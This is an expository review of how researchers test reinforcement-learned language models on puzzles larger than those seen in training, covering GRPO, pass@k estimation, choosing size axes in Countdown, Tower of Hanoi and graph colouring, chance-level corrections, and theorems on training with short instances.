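# Testing reinforcement-learned language models on puzzles larger than those they trained on

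## What the test asks and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning can make a language model good at solving puzzles. The model attempts a puzzle many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. After enough practice, the model usually solves new puzzles of the sizes it trained on. Its score on these small puzzles does not show whether it has learned a procedure that also works on larger ones or a method that is only good enough for small ones. Researchers therefore keep the larger puzzles out of training and test the model on them afterwards. Grillo, Toccaceli and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond Interpolation* that a larger puzzle can separate a model that has learned the principles from one that has memorised patterns, because it has the same rules but lies clearly outside the training data. Their models were graph neural networks,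 which work on nodes and edges instead of text.

Puzzles suit this purpose because a program, called a generator, can produce them in any quantity and at any size. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is a library of more than 100 generators. Each has a verifier, which checks answers without human judgement, and parameters that control difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word. An *instance* is one puzzle from a generator with fixed rules, and its *size* is the number that the generator increases to make the instance larger.

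In the number game Countdown, for example, the player gets n numbers and a target, and has to combine all the numbers with +, −, × and ÷ into an expression that equals the target. With 4, 3, 2, 2 and the target 16, the expression 2 × 2 × 3 + 4 works. The size of a puzzle is n. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on n = 3 and n = 4 and tested them on n = 5 and n = 6. The *training range* is the range of sizes used in training, here 3 to 4. The *size ratio* is the test size divided by the largest size in the training range, so n = 6 has a size ratio of 1.5. An *accuracy-by-size curve* plots accuracy against size, inside the training range and beyond it.

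A model could score well inside the training range with either of two kinds of method. A *general algorithm* is one procedure that solves puzzles of any size, given enough steps and no errors. A *size-bound heuristic* gives right answers only up to some size, or only on puzzles with features that are common at small sizes.

### How the model learns

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text (pretraining), and sometimes continue on a selected corpus, such as worked solutions (midtraining). The *base model* is the model as it stands when reinforcement learning begins, and it may already have had training beyond pretraining. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from pretrained models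 for mathematics. For programming, they followed the common practice of starting from models already tuned to follow instructions, because training is less stable without that step.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program scores the model's final answer but not the steps leading to it. The program compares the answer with the correct one, or runs it through a check, and returns 1 or 0. Some researchers add a small bonus for correct formatting. Park and colleagues, for example, gave 0.1 for a well-formed expression and 0.9 for a correct one.

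Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm as a cheaper form of an older one, PPO, which needs a second network of about the model's own size to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO does without that network. The model samples a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average reward serves as the yardstick. For an answer with reward r,

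advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far the model may move. If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the instance has no effect on the model through its reward. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) write that the problems where every answer fails are the ones the model most needs to learn from.

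The model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers, which matters a great deal for larger puzzles. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) explain in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that it therefore cannot run an arbitrary number of loop iterations in a single pass. But every token it writes becomes input for the next one, so writing acts as an outer loop and a longer puzzle can have a longer solution. The *token budget* limits the length of that solution by setting the largest number of tokens the model may write before the evaluation cuts its answer off. Park and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens at n = 3 and 4, 2,048 at n = 5 and 4,096 at n = 6.

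### A toy case

In an invented example, each puzzle gives one fact, such as "Ada is a wug", and a shuffled list of if-then rules. The model has to say which of four statements follows. If the rules include "if Ada is a wug, Ada is a dax" and "if Ada is a dax, Ada is a fep", then "Ada is a fep" follows, through a chain of length 2. The three wrong statements lie at the ends of equally long chains, but those chains start from statements about Ada that the puzzle doesn't give. The size of a puzzle is the length of its chain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a real puzzle of this type, ScaleLogic, in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*

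A model could start from the fact, find the rule that applies, write down the conclusion, and repeat until it reaches one of the four statements. If it makes no mistakes, this method gives the right answer for puzzles of any length. A model could also use a fixed lookup that covers at most four rules. If four rules are enough to reach one of the statements, the lookup gives the right answer. Otherwise, the model guesses and is right one time in four. The table also includes a lookup that covers ten rules.

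| Method | Lengths 1 to 4 | Lengths 5 to 10 | Length 11 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule at a time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four-step lookup | 100% | about 25% | about 25% |
| Ten-step lookup | 100% | 100% | about 25% |

A researcher who trains and tests on lengths 1 to 4 sees 100% accuracy in every case, and more test instances of those lengths will not help. At length 8, a sample of 200 instances is enough to expose the four-step lookup, which should get about 50 right, give or take about 6, while the rule-by-rule procedure gets all 200.

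The training reward cannot distinguish these methods either. Within the training range, each method earns the full reward on every sample, so every advantage is zero and GRPO does not push the model from the lookup to the general procedure. The model's final method then depends on what it came across earlier in training and what the base model tended to write.

### What success and failure establish

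Success at a larger size rules out methods whose limit lies below that size. A score of 100% at length 8 excludes the four-step lookup but not the ten-step lookup. A test at length 20 could exclude the ten-step lookup, but not one of thirty steps. No finite test can show that a method is unbounded. Still, the evidence improves as the size ratio grows, because training on lengths 1 to 4 never rewards a model for being able to handle length 20, and a bounded method that reaches so far beyond its training would need some other explanation. Intermediate scores can include correct guesses. In the toy puzzle, a model that derived the answer on one instance in five and guessed on the rest would score 40% at length 8.

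Failure is harder to interpret. It shows that the model did not carry out a working method at that size under those conditions, but not why. The model may have no such method, or it may have one and run out of tokens. At 30 tokens per rule, a budget of 1,024 is enough for 34 rules, so at length 40 the rule-by-rule procedure would produce no answer and score below the lookup that guesses. Small slips can also accumulate over a long solution, or the model may drop a method it has. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained a model to find which inputs to a function give a certain output. The model mostly derived its answers step by step on instances like those in training, but on harder ones it often resorted to trying candidates by brute force.

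Even a model that has learned roughly the right procedure is unlikely to get a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues think some decline with length is probably unavoidable, because training is noisy and the network computes with finite precision.

### Counting success over several attempts

Language models sample their answers, so the same model can fail an instance once and solve it on the next try. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to an instance is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an estimator for it. Draw n samples for an instance, with n at least as large as k, and count the correct ones, c. Then

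pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all instances, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain only wrong answers. With 16 samples, 4 of them correct, and k = 4, the estimate is 1 − 495/1,820, or about 73%. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed accuracy p, here 25%, and compute 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 68%. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low.

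Researchers use pass@k with a large k to find out whether a model can solve an instance at all, but lucky guesses can make a model look more capable than it is. In the if-then puzzle, a model that only guesses has a pass@4 of 68% and a pass@16 of 99%. Yue and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem in mathematics, where a faulty solution can still end in the right number, so they read the solutions to check the reasoning. Among the grade-school problems that their base model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time, 24 out of 25 had at least one solution with sound reasoning.

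### History: networks trained on worked answers

The question is older than RLVR. *DART* (2026) traces it to networks such as the Neural Turing Machine and the Neural GPU, which learned procedures like copying and addition and could apply them to longer inputs than they had trained on. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) framed it in terms of small and large puzzles. They trained recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, to compute the running sum of the bits modulo two at each position in a 32-bit string. The networks solved only 25 to 35% of 40-bit strings with about as many iterations as in training, but more than 90% with extra iterations. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved about half of the 13 × 13 ones, and more than 70% with five more iterations. Ordinary networks without the repeated block did much worse and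 could not run extra iterations.

Zhou and colleagues studied this question in transformers in 2023, treating success on longer inputs as a sign that a model had learned the correct underlying algorithm. A transformer trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 did so almost perfectly at length 100, but transformers failed to extend to longer inputs on other tasks. To explain the difference, the researchers conjectured that a transformer tends to extend to longer inputs if a short program in RASP-L, a small language modelled on what transformer layers can compute, solves the task at every length. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on longer inputs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes a successor to this framework, C-RASP, as the most predictive account so far,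 though with open problems. Results still depend heavily on the puzzle. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), a network trained on solved instances of Block World, a puzzle about stacking blocks, declined slowly beyond its training sizes, to 75% at size 10, while the best network on the Tower of Hanoi scored 0% at that size.

### Why reinforcement learning reopened the question

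In that earlier work, the researchers supplied the answers and often designed the format of the intermediate steps. Under reinforcement learning, the model gets no solution to copy. Grillo and colleagues contrast supervised benchmarks, which often lead a network through the steps of a known algorithm, with training by reward, where an agent may use any algorithm that earns the reward. For a language model, the algorithm is the text it writes, which could follow a new procedure or one that the base model already wrote occasionally.

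Researchers disagree about which of these happens. Yue and colleagues found that trained models beat their base models at pass@1, but that the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128. They concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write solutions to competition problems and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed. Substituting about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Each substitution also influences everything the base model writes after it, so changing a few tokens may still have a large effect. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training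 changed the model's final output distribution but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Other findings fit this picture less well. Park and colleagues removed a family of expression patterns from the Countdown training set. The base model could write these patterns, but very rarely did so on the puzzles that needed them, even at 512 times the training budget. After reinforcement learning on the remaining patterns, the model learned to use them. Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point, but their method adds a few solutions from a teacher, so the gain does not come from reinforcement learning alone. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that hard problems do the most to widen what a model can solve, and describes the question as still under debate.

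Whether a procedure is new is a separate question from whether it is general. Suppose the base model in the if-then puzzle follows the rules one at a time in 2% of its samples and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy on long chains would be 26.5%, hardly distinguishable from chance. RLVR could raise the 2% to nearly 100%, and the model would then solve long chains by a procedure it already had before training. RLVR could also produce a four-step lookup that the base model never used and that would fail at length 5. Testing the trained model on longer chains distinguishes the general procedure from the lookup, but finding out whether either is new requires running the base model on the same instances and reading its output.

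## Choosing a puzzle and a measure of its size

In the if-then puzzle, a chain with one more rule takes one more step to solve and one more line to write down. Most puzzles do not grow so evenly. One more disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, while one more number in Countdown adds one operation to the answer but multiplies the number of expressions a solver might have to try. A researcher testing a model on larger puzzles therefore has to choose what to enlarge and know what else grows with it.

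### Elements, steps, candidates and tokens

"Larger" can refer to the number of elements in the puzzle, steps in its shortest solution, candidates a solver could search through, or tokens in the answer.

The Tower of Hanoi starts with N discs of different sizes stacked on one of three pegs. The player must rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the other N − 1 have to go to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore has 2^N − 1 moves. Each move is simple to choose. Every other move shifts the smallest disc one peg along in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disc.

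In knights and knaves, each of n people either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which from their statements. An example from Reasoning Gym, the library of generators by Stojanovski and colleagues, calls the truth-tellers sages and the liars fools. Zoey says that Riley is a fool, and Riley says that Zoey or Riley is a sage. If Zoey were a sage, Riley would be a fool telling the truth, which is impossible. So Zoey is a fool, her statement is false, and Riley is a sage. There are 2^n possible assignments, four in this case, but a solver who reasons like this does not have to try them all.

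In graph colouring, the solver gives each of N vertices one of q colours so that no edge connects two vertices of the same colour. The table compares these puzzles with Countdown. Cat stands for the Catalan numbers, which the next part explains.

| Puzzle | Steps in the shortest solution | Candidates | Candidates at sizes 5 and 10 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, N discs, three pegs | 2^N − 1 moves | 3^N arrangements | 243 and 59,049 | 2^N − 1 moves |
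| Knights and knaves, n people | depends on the statements | 2^n assignments | 32 and 1,024 | n labels |
| Countdown, n numbers | n − 1 operations | n! × Cat(n − 1) × 4^(n − 1) expressions | 430,080 and about 4.6 × 10^15 | one expression |
| Graph colouring, N vertices, three colours | N choices of colour | 3^N colourings | 243 and 59,049 | N colours |

Training a model up to size 5 and testing it at size 10 gives a size ratio of 2 in every row, but the tests differ greatly. The answer becomes 33 times as long in the Tower of Hanoi and only twice as long in knights and knaves. The Tower of Hanoi and three-colour graph colouring have the same number of candidates, but a Hanoi solver can ignore them because the rule for the smallest disc determines every move. Nobody knows a comparable rule for colouring arbitrary graphs. A model that fails on ten discs may only have lost its place in a long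 routine. Failure on a ten-vertex graph is more probably an error in the search, because the answer is short.

The final answer is also only part of what the model writes. In Countdown with five numbers, the answer fits on one line, but *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) reports that a written-out search can run to 60,000 tokens. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long outputs, measures difficulty by the length of the search. All of its Countdown puzzles have four numbers, none above 50. A program solves 10,000 of them by depth-first search, which follows one line of attempts to its end before backing up, and the benchmark sorts the puzzles by the number of tokens in the record of the search. The search stops when it hits the target, so puzzles with four numbers can have records of very different lengths.

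### Counting Countdown expressions

To write a Countdown expression, a solver puts the n numbers in some order, which can happen in n! ways. It then places brackets so that each operation combines exactly two things. The number of ways to do this is the Catalan number Cat(n − 1), which is 2, 5, 14 and 42 for n = 3 to 6. Finally it chooses one of four operations for each of the n − 1 gaps. The number of written expressions is therefore

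n! × Cat(n − 1) × 4^(n − 1).

The number of candidates is 24 × 5 × 64 = 7,680 for n = 4 and 720 × 42 × 1,024 = 30,965,760 for n = 6. Going from four numbers to six multiplies the number of candidates by 4,032, although n grows only by a factor of 1.5.

This formula agrees with a count in Hutton's *The countdown problem*, which analyses the television version of the game, where players may leave numbers out. Hutton reports 33,665,406 expressions for a puzzle with six numbers, and adding up the formula over every choice of one to six numbers gives the same total. Under 14% of these expressions are valid in his version, which allows only positive whole numbers as intermediate results.

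Many expressions are the same calculation written differently, such as a + b and b + a. Du (2008), in *Number of inequivalent expressions involving n operands*, counts each calculation once. Cohen (2026), in *The number of non-isomorphic arithmetic expressions that can be constructed*, also treats two expressions as the same if they differ only in which number stands where, so a − b and b − a share one form. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists these counts in *Number of non-isomorphic arithmetic expressions with n variables*. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) instead counts search paths, in which a solver repeatedly picks two of the remaining numbers and replaces them with a result. With four numbers, there are 6 pairs to choose from, then 3, then 1, and four operations each time, which makes 1,152 paths. The other path counts in the table are calculated the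 same way.

| Numbers | Written expressions | Search paths | Different calculations | Different forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 192 | 48 | 68 | 18 |
| 4 | 7,680 | 1,152 | 1,170 | 93 |
| 5 | 430,080 | 46,080 | 27,142 | 500 |
| 6 | 30,965,760 | 2,764,800 | 793,002 | 2,844 |
| Growth from 4 to 6 | 4,032 times | 2,400 times | 678 times | 31 times |

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) cites another figure, Katz and colleagues' bound on the state space, which is over 5,400 times larger for six numbers than for four. The relevant count depends on the method the model might be using. If it writes expressions at random, the number of written expressions matters. A search that never repeats a calculation would face 678 times as many calculations at n = 6 as at n = 4. A model that has memorised useful forms and tries different numbers in them needs only 31 times as many forms, so its accuracy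 might fall much more slowly than the growth in written expressions would suggest.

Countdown is hard at large n however its size is counted. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* also cites Katz and colleagues for the result that deciding whether a Countdown puzzle has a solution is NP-complete, so no known algorithm decides every instance in time bounded by a fixed power of the puzzle's size.

### Size is not hardness

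Two instances of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. With the numbers 1, 3, 7, 10, 25 and 50 and the target 765, Hutton's program found 780 solutions, or 49 once it excluded trivial variants such as swapped sums. A target with a single solution would be much harder to reach by trial and error. *The (Final) countdown* (2015) describes making the game more difficult either by adding numbers or by keeping the six numbers and choosing a target that takes many operations to reach.

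Physicists and computer scientists have studied what makes graph colouring hard most closely in random graphs, where the mean degree (the average number of edges at a vertex) matters as much as the number of vertices. In very large random graphs, three colours are typically enough if the mean degree is below a threshold and typically not enough above it. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) gives this threshold as 4.687 for three colours and 13.669 for five. A graph of 1,000 vertices with a mean degree of 1 is easy to colour with three colours, but one of 200 vertices with a mean degree near 4.687 can be very hard.

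Instances can become too hard for an algorithm well before they stop having solutions. The best algorithm that Skenderi and colleagues tested, a local search that repeatedly changes one vertex at a time, stopped finding three-colourings of large graphs at a mean degree of about 4.4, although a typical graph has one up to 4.687. For five colours, it stopped finding colourings at about 13.0. On graphs of up to 256 vertices, a graph neural network solved 92.5% of the three-colour instances that at least one algorithm could solve, but only 68.7% of the five-colour ones of the same sizes.

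A generator that keeps the edge probability fixed will unintentionally make larger graphs denser. InstaDeep's *graph coloring*, a reinforcement learning environment, by default generates graphs of 20 vertices with an edge between any two of them with probability 0.8. The mean degree is then 0.8 × 19 = 15.2, and at 40 vertices it would be 31.2. With an edge probability of 0.4 and three colours, going from 10 vertices to 20 raises the mean degree from 3.6 to 7.6. The threshold is not sharp in such small graphs, but most of the 20-vertex graphs will have no valid colouring, so a fall in accuracy would be weak evidence about the model's ability. Dividing the desired mean degree by N − 1 gives the edge probability that keeps it constant. Skenderi and colleagues vary size and density separately. Their training graphs have 16 to 256 vertices and their larger test graphs have 512 to 16,384, over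 the same range of densities.

### New symbols at larger sizes

A 9 × 9 Sudoku uses nine digits, and a 16 × 16 one needs seven more symbols. A model that has learned a general method may still fail on the larger grid because it cannot handle a new symbol such as 14. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent networks on worked 9 × 9 puzzles, without reinforcement learning. Two existing designs could not take a 16 × 16 puzzle as input because they store a separate learned vector for each symbol and had none for the new ones.

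The researchers then built a network that treats all symbols alike, so the new symbols in larger puzzles were no longer an obstacle. It solved 93.7% of the 9 × 9 puzzles but none of the 216 puzzles of size 16 × 16. It did show partial ability on the larger grids, where it filled about 52% of the blank cells correctly, while random filling would get about 6%.

Smaller grids helped to separate the two explanations for the older designs' failure. Both older networks solved 0% of 4 × 4 Sudokus, while the new one solved 95.5%. Unfamiliar symbols cannot explain the older networks' failure on these grids, because every symbol in a 4 × 4 Sudoku also appears in a 9 × 9 one.

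A language model can at least read and write "14", but if it has never used the number as a Sudoku symbol, the same doubt remains. Grillo and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing suitable puzzles. One of their five criteria was that larger instances should introduce few new elements or larger values and keep the number of possible actions the same. They excluded Sudoku on these grounds and chose six other puzzles, including Light Up and Tents. If a puzzle needs more labels as it grows, the generator can draw them from the full set at every size. For example, if the test graphs have 50 vertices, a training graph of 10 vertices can use ten random labels between 1 and 50.

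### Chance levels that change with size

If a knights and knaves puzzle with n people has one solution, a model that guesses at random will identify everyone correctly with probability 2^−n, which is 25% for two people, 12.5% for three and 1.6% for six. In a multiple-choice puzzle such as the if-then one, the chance of guessing correctly is the same at every size.

This can create a decline where the method has not become any less reliable. Suppose a model works out the answer on 60% of instances at every size and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 70% with two people and 60.6% with six. A simple correction removes the effect:

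corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

The correction gives 60% at both sizes. In the if-then puzzle, it lowers the score of the model that derived one answer in five from 40% back to 20%. It assumes that the model either derives the whole answer or guesses all of it, which is often untrue. A model that identifies everyone but one person and guesses the last is right half the time at any size, and only its written reasoning would reveal the guess.

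### Instances without a solution

Changing the target in Hutton's example from 765 to 831 makes the puzzle unsolvable. If a generator produces such puzzles, even a perfect model will fail on them. If they become more common at larger sizes, the accuracy-by-size curve will fall for a reason unrelated to the model. A widely discussed test of reasoning models included unsolvable river-crossing puzzles.

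A solver that can prove when there is no solution therefore has to check every instance. Skenderi and colleagues instead counted an instance as soluble if at least one of their algorithms solved it. Their algorithms solved 11,750 of 20,000 three-colour test instances and 9,184 of 20,000 five-colour ones. The others may have no colouring, or may have one that every algorithm missed. This method is adequate for comparing algorithms, but it does not give a model's true accuracy.

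Exhaustive solvers can also fail on large puzzles. Freinschlag and colleagues report that Z3, a general-purpose solver, solved only 42 of 100 Sudoku puzzles of size 25 × 25, and their test set at that size has 42 puzzles. A test that keeps only the puzzles the solver can finish may favour easier ones. The alternative is to start from a solution and build the puzzle around it, for instance by writing a random Countdown expression and using its value as the target. This guarantees a solution but can bias the generator towards certain kinds of puzzle.

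Insoluble instances can also be a legitimate part of the task. In Reasoning Gym's shortest-path puzzle, the model has to find a way through a grid in which 40% of the cells are blocked by default, and the correct answer is "infeasible" if there is none. A model that always answers "infeasible" scores the share of grids without a path. That share can vary with grid size, so the researcher has to measure it at each size and treat it as the chance level.

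### Easy and hard settings in Reasoning Gym

Stojanovski and colleagues distinguish the parameters that control difficulty from two other kinds. Structural parameters determine basic properties such as the depth of a proof or the types of constraint, while stylistic parameters change names, number formats or wording and should not affect difficulty. The researchers published an easy and a hard configuration for nearly every task.

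| Task | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 3–7 discs, 3–4 pegs | 5–10 discs, 3–4 pegs |
| Knights and knaves | 2 people, depth and width of 2 | 3 people, depth and width of 3 |
| Countdown | 4–6 numbers | 3–9 numbers |
| Graph colouring | 10 vertices, 3 colours | 10–20 vertices, 4 colours |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 8–12 blanks | 6–10 blanks |
| Sorting | 3–10 numbers from −100 to 100 | 50–100 numbers from −500 to 500 |

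Few of these pairs vary only one quantity. The hard colouring task adds vertices but also a colour, which makes any given graph easier to colour. The hard Countdown task includes puzzles with three numbers, fewer than any puzzle in the easy task, and the hard version of the small Sudoku leaves fewer cells to fill. In the Tower of Hanoi, adding a peg can shorten the solution more than adding discs lengthens it. Ten discs take 1,023 moves with three pegs but only 49 with four, so a puzzle from the hard range can have a shorter solution than one with seven discs and three pegs, which takes 127 moves.

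Stojanovski and colleagues tested existing models on the easy and hard configurations without training them on either. On the hard settings, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from early 2025, scored 63.5% and 59.5% overall, while Llama 4 Maverick, a general-purpose model, scored 41.5%. From easy to hard, results fell by 71.9% for o3-mini and 61.8% for DeepSeek-R1 in code, 33.8% and 29.6% in graph puzzles, 33.1% and 11.8% in geometry, and 25.6% and 27.9% in algorithmic tasks. The researchers call this a difficulty cliff and suspect that the models apply solution templates instead of robust strategies.

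The drops are large, but they do not by themselves support that explanation. Most hard configurations change several things at once, so a drop could come from longer inputs, larger numbers or denser constraints as well as from a method that fails beyond some size. The steepest drop was in code. One of the two code tasks is to work out what a short program prints, and its setting is an abstract difficulty level that rises from 1 to 2. The researchers also did not know which sizes these models had trained on, so they could not calculate the ratio of test size to training size. The generators are still well suited to the test if the researcher ignores the ready-made configurations and changes one parameter at a time.

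### What a good size axis needs

- One parameter grows while the others stay fixed. ScaleLogic, for example, has separate controls for the depth of a proof and the kind of logic it uses.
- The researcher knows how steps, candidates and written working grow with that parameter, and sets the token budget accordingly.
- Density, number of solutions or whatever else governs hardness stays constant, or appears in the results next to the size.
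- Small instances already contain the symbols and value ranges of the large ones.
- Each size has its own chance level.
- A solver has confirmed that every instance has a solution, or that "no solution" is the right answer.
- There is room to grow. Countdown multiplies its written expressions by 4,032 at a size ratio of 1.5, while a chain of if-then rules can become ten times longer with only ten times as many steps.

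## Choosing the sizes to train on

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model can learn from an instance only if at least one of its sampled answers is correct. On large instances, that may almost never happen. Suppose a model gets each step of a chain right 80% of the time and must get every step right. At length 4, about 41% of its answers are correct, and roughly 98% of groups of eight sampled answers contain both correct and wrong ones. At length 20, only 1.2% of answers are correct, and about 91% of groups contain no correct answer. At length 40, one group in a thousand contains a correct answer, so training only at that length would use almost all of the computing time on instances from which the model learns nothing.

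Giving the model answer options hides the problem without solving it. In the if-then puzzle, 90% of groups contain a correct answer even if the model guesses every time, but training then rewards whatever the model wrote before a lucky guess. Training only on small instances has a different risk, because the four-step lookup earns the full reward there. The range of training sizes therefore affects both whether the model learns anything and which shortcuts earn reward.

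### A theorem about short instances

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simple puzzle with two separate chains of n vertices each. The model receives all the edges in arbitrary order, followed by a starting vertex, and has to find the last vertex of the starting vertex's chain. It writes one vertex at a time until it writes the last vertex of either chain. The reward is 1 for the correct end and 0 for the other. The size of an instance is the distance from the starting vertex to the end of its chain, which ranges from 1 to n − 1. The number of edges is the same at every distance.

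The reward does not determine which method a model uses, because at least two methods earn close to the full reward. A model can step forward along the chain until it reaches the end. It can also wander, mostly stepping backwards and only occasionally forwards. This can take arbitrarily long, but the model will still nearly always finish at the right end if it almost never crosses to the other chain.

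To make training tractable, the researchers reduce the transformer to a single layer with linear attention, which omits the usual softmax normalisation. They train only one of its two weight matrices, treat all vertices alike at the start, and allow the model to write only vertices, never the same one twice in a row. They follow the exact average gradient in continuous time instead of sampling answers. The model starts with a slight preference for stepping forward over stepping back, to stand in for pretraining, and with some chance of switching chains. Because of the symmetry between vertices, the probabilities of a forward step, a backward step and a switch describe the model's behaviour everywhere on the chains.

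The proof turns on *long jumps*, moves that change the distance to the end by two or more. After a long jump, the model is equally likely to finish at either end. If h is the chance of at least one long jump during an attempt, then

chance of the right end = (1 − h) × (chance without a long jump) + h/2.

The result of an attempt with a long jump is effectively a coin toss, so the reward is linked to the steps the model took only in attempts without one. If each step has a 10% chance of being a long jump, about 73% of three-step attempts have no long jumps, compared with only 0.5% of 50-step attempts.

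The theorem requires a share c of the training instances to start within some distance s of the end, where s stays the same however long the chains are. The remaining instances must start more than a fixed fraction of n away, which leaves a gap between the easy and the hard ones. The researchers think this second requirement is an artefact of their proof. Under these conditions, a training time of order

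n² / (c × ε²)

is enough to make every step a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds from any starting vertex, including distances that never occurred in training. Halving the share of short instances doubles the bound.

The guarantee applies to single steps, so long chains need a very small ε. At ε = 0.01, a model would get through 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. At ε = 0.001, it would do so 90% of the time, but the bound on training time is 100 times as large.

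Conversely, Ran-Milo and colleagues also prove that if every training instance starts more than a fixed fraction of n away from the end, the model hardly changes from its initial state unless training time grows exponentially with n.

### How far the theorem applies to real models

Real language models violate most of these assumptions. They have many layers and softmax attention, and developers train all the weights on sampled answers. The main results held in simulations where the researchers trained both matrices from a random start with sampled gradients. Other differences matter more for tests on larger puzzles. In the theorem n is fixed, so the model never has to read a puzzle longer than those it trained on. The simplified model also cannot represent anything like the four-step lookup. The same few probabilities govern its moves at every vertex, so it cannot use one method near the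 end of a chain and another far away. Once it has learned to step forward, it can solve longer chains almost automatically. A model with many layers can follow several edges at once, so it may learn a shortcut that works only for short distances. The theorem is good evidence that short instances help learning get started, but much weaker evidence that a real model will then learn a general algorithm.

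An experiment with language models suggests the same. Each puzzle was a system of equations in which the model had to find the value of one variable, and its size measured how much reasoning it needed. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained both the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a small model that they had pretrained on worked solutions to simpler puzzles of the same kind.

| Base model | Sizes in training | Test size | Accuracy |
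|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 15 | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 15 | 91.6% |
| Small pretrained model | 20 only | 20 | 43.2% |
| Small pretrained model | 1 to 20 | 20 | 84.8% |
| Small pretrained model | 1 to 17 | 20 | 78.7% |

Qwen did far better at size 15 when trained on sizes 1 to 10 than when trained on size 15 itself. A mixture of sizes is also more varied, which could help by itself. The researchers therefore held constant the number of different sizes, the share of the hardest size and the amount of training. Including short instances still improved accuracy substantially. Whether the 52.9% reflects any learning depends on how well the base model already did at that size.

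Language models trained only on very simple puzzles did not generalize to the hard ones. In this respect, the experiment contradicts a direct reading of the theorem, which allows every training instance to be short (c = 1).

### When the smallest size leaves out a step

Another theorem suggests one reason very small instances may not be enough. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model searches a tree in which each internal node has k children and one leaf is the goal. At each step, the model observes only which node it is on and whether that node is internal, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can then move down to a child or back up to the parent, but repeating a move at the same node ends the attempt. The model earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and gets no other feedback. It has no demonstrations to copy,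 unlike the networks in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026), which are trained on selected records of searches.

Yang and colleagues use a small transformer with two attention heads to learn depth-first search, where the size of an instance is the depth of the tree. One head can keep track of the children the model has already tried, and the other can detect dead ends. They prove that training on trees of depth 1 brings the success rate on those trees as close to 100% as desired, while the rate on deeper trees falls by a factor of about k with every extra level. The model learns to leave a wrong leaf and to avoid repeating a move. But a tree of depth 1 has only one internal node, the root, and one of its children is always the goal, so training never includes leaving an internal node whose children have all failed.

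Trees of depth 2 include that situation. After further training on them, the model finds the goal with probability at least 1 − ε in any tree of depth up to L, wherever the goal is. The researcher has to choose L in advance, however, and the bound on training time grows as k^L. With three children per node, extending the guarantee from depth 4 to depth 8 multiplies the bound by 81. In simulations with k = 3, Yang and colleagues ran 1,000 updates at depth 1 and 49,600 at depth 2, then tested the model on trees of up to depth 4, a size ratio of 2. The results broadly agreed with the theory. As in the chain puzzle, the network's design closely fits the solution, which makes extending to larger trees easier than it would be for a general language model.

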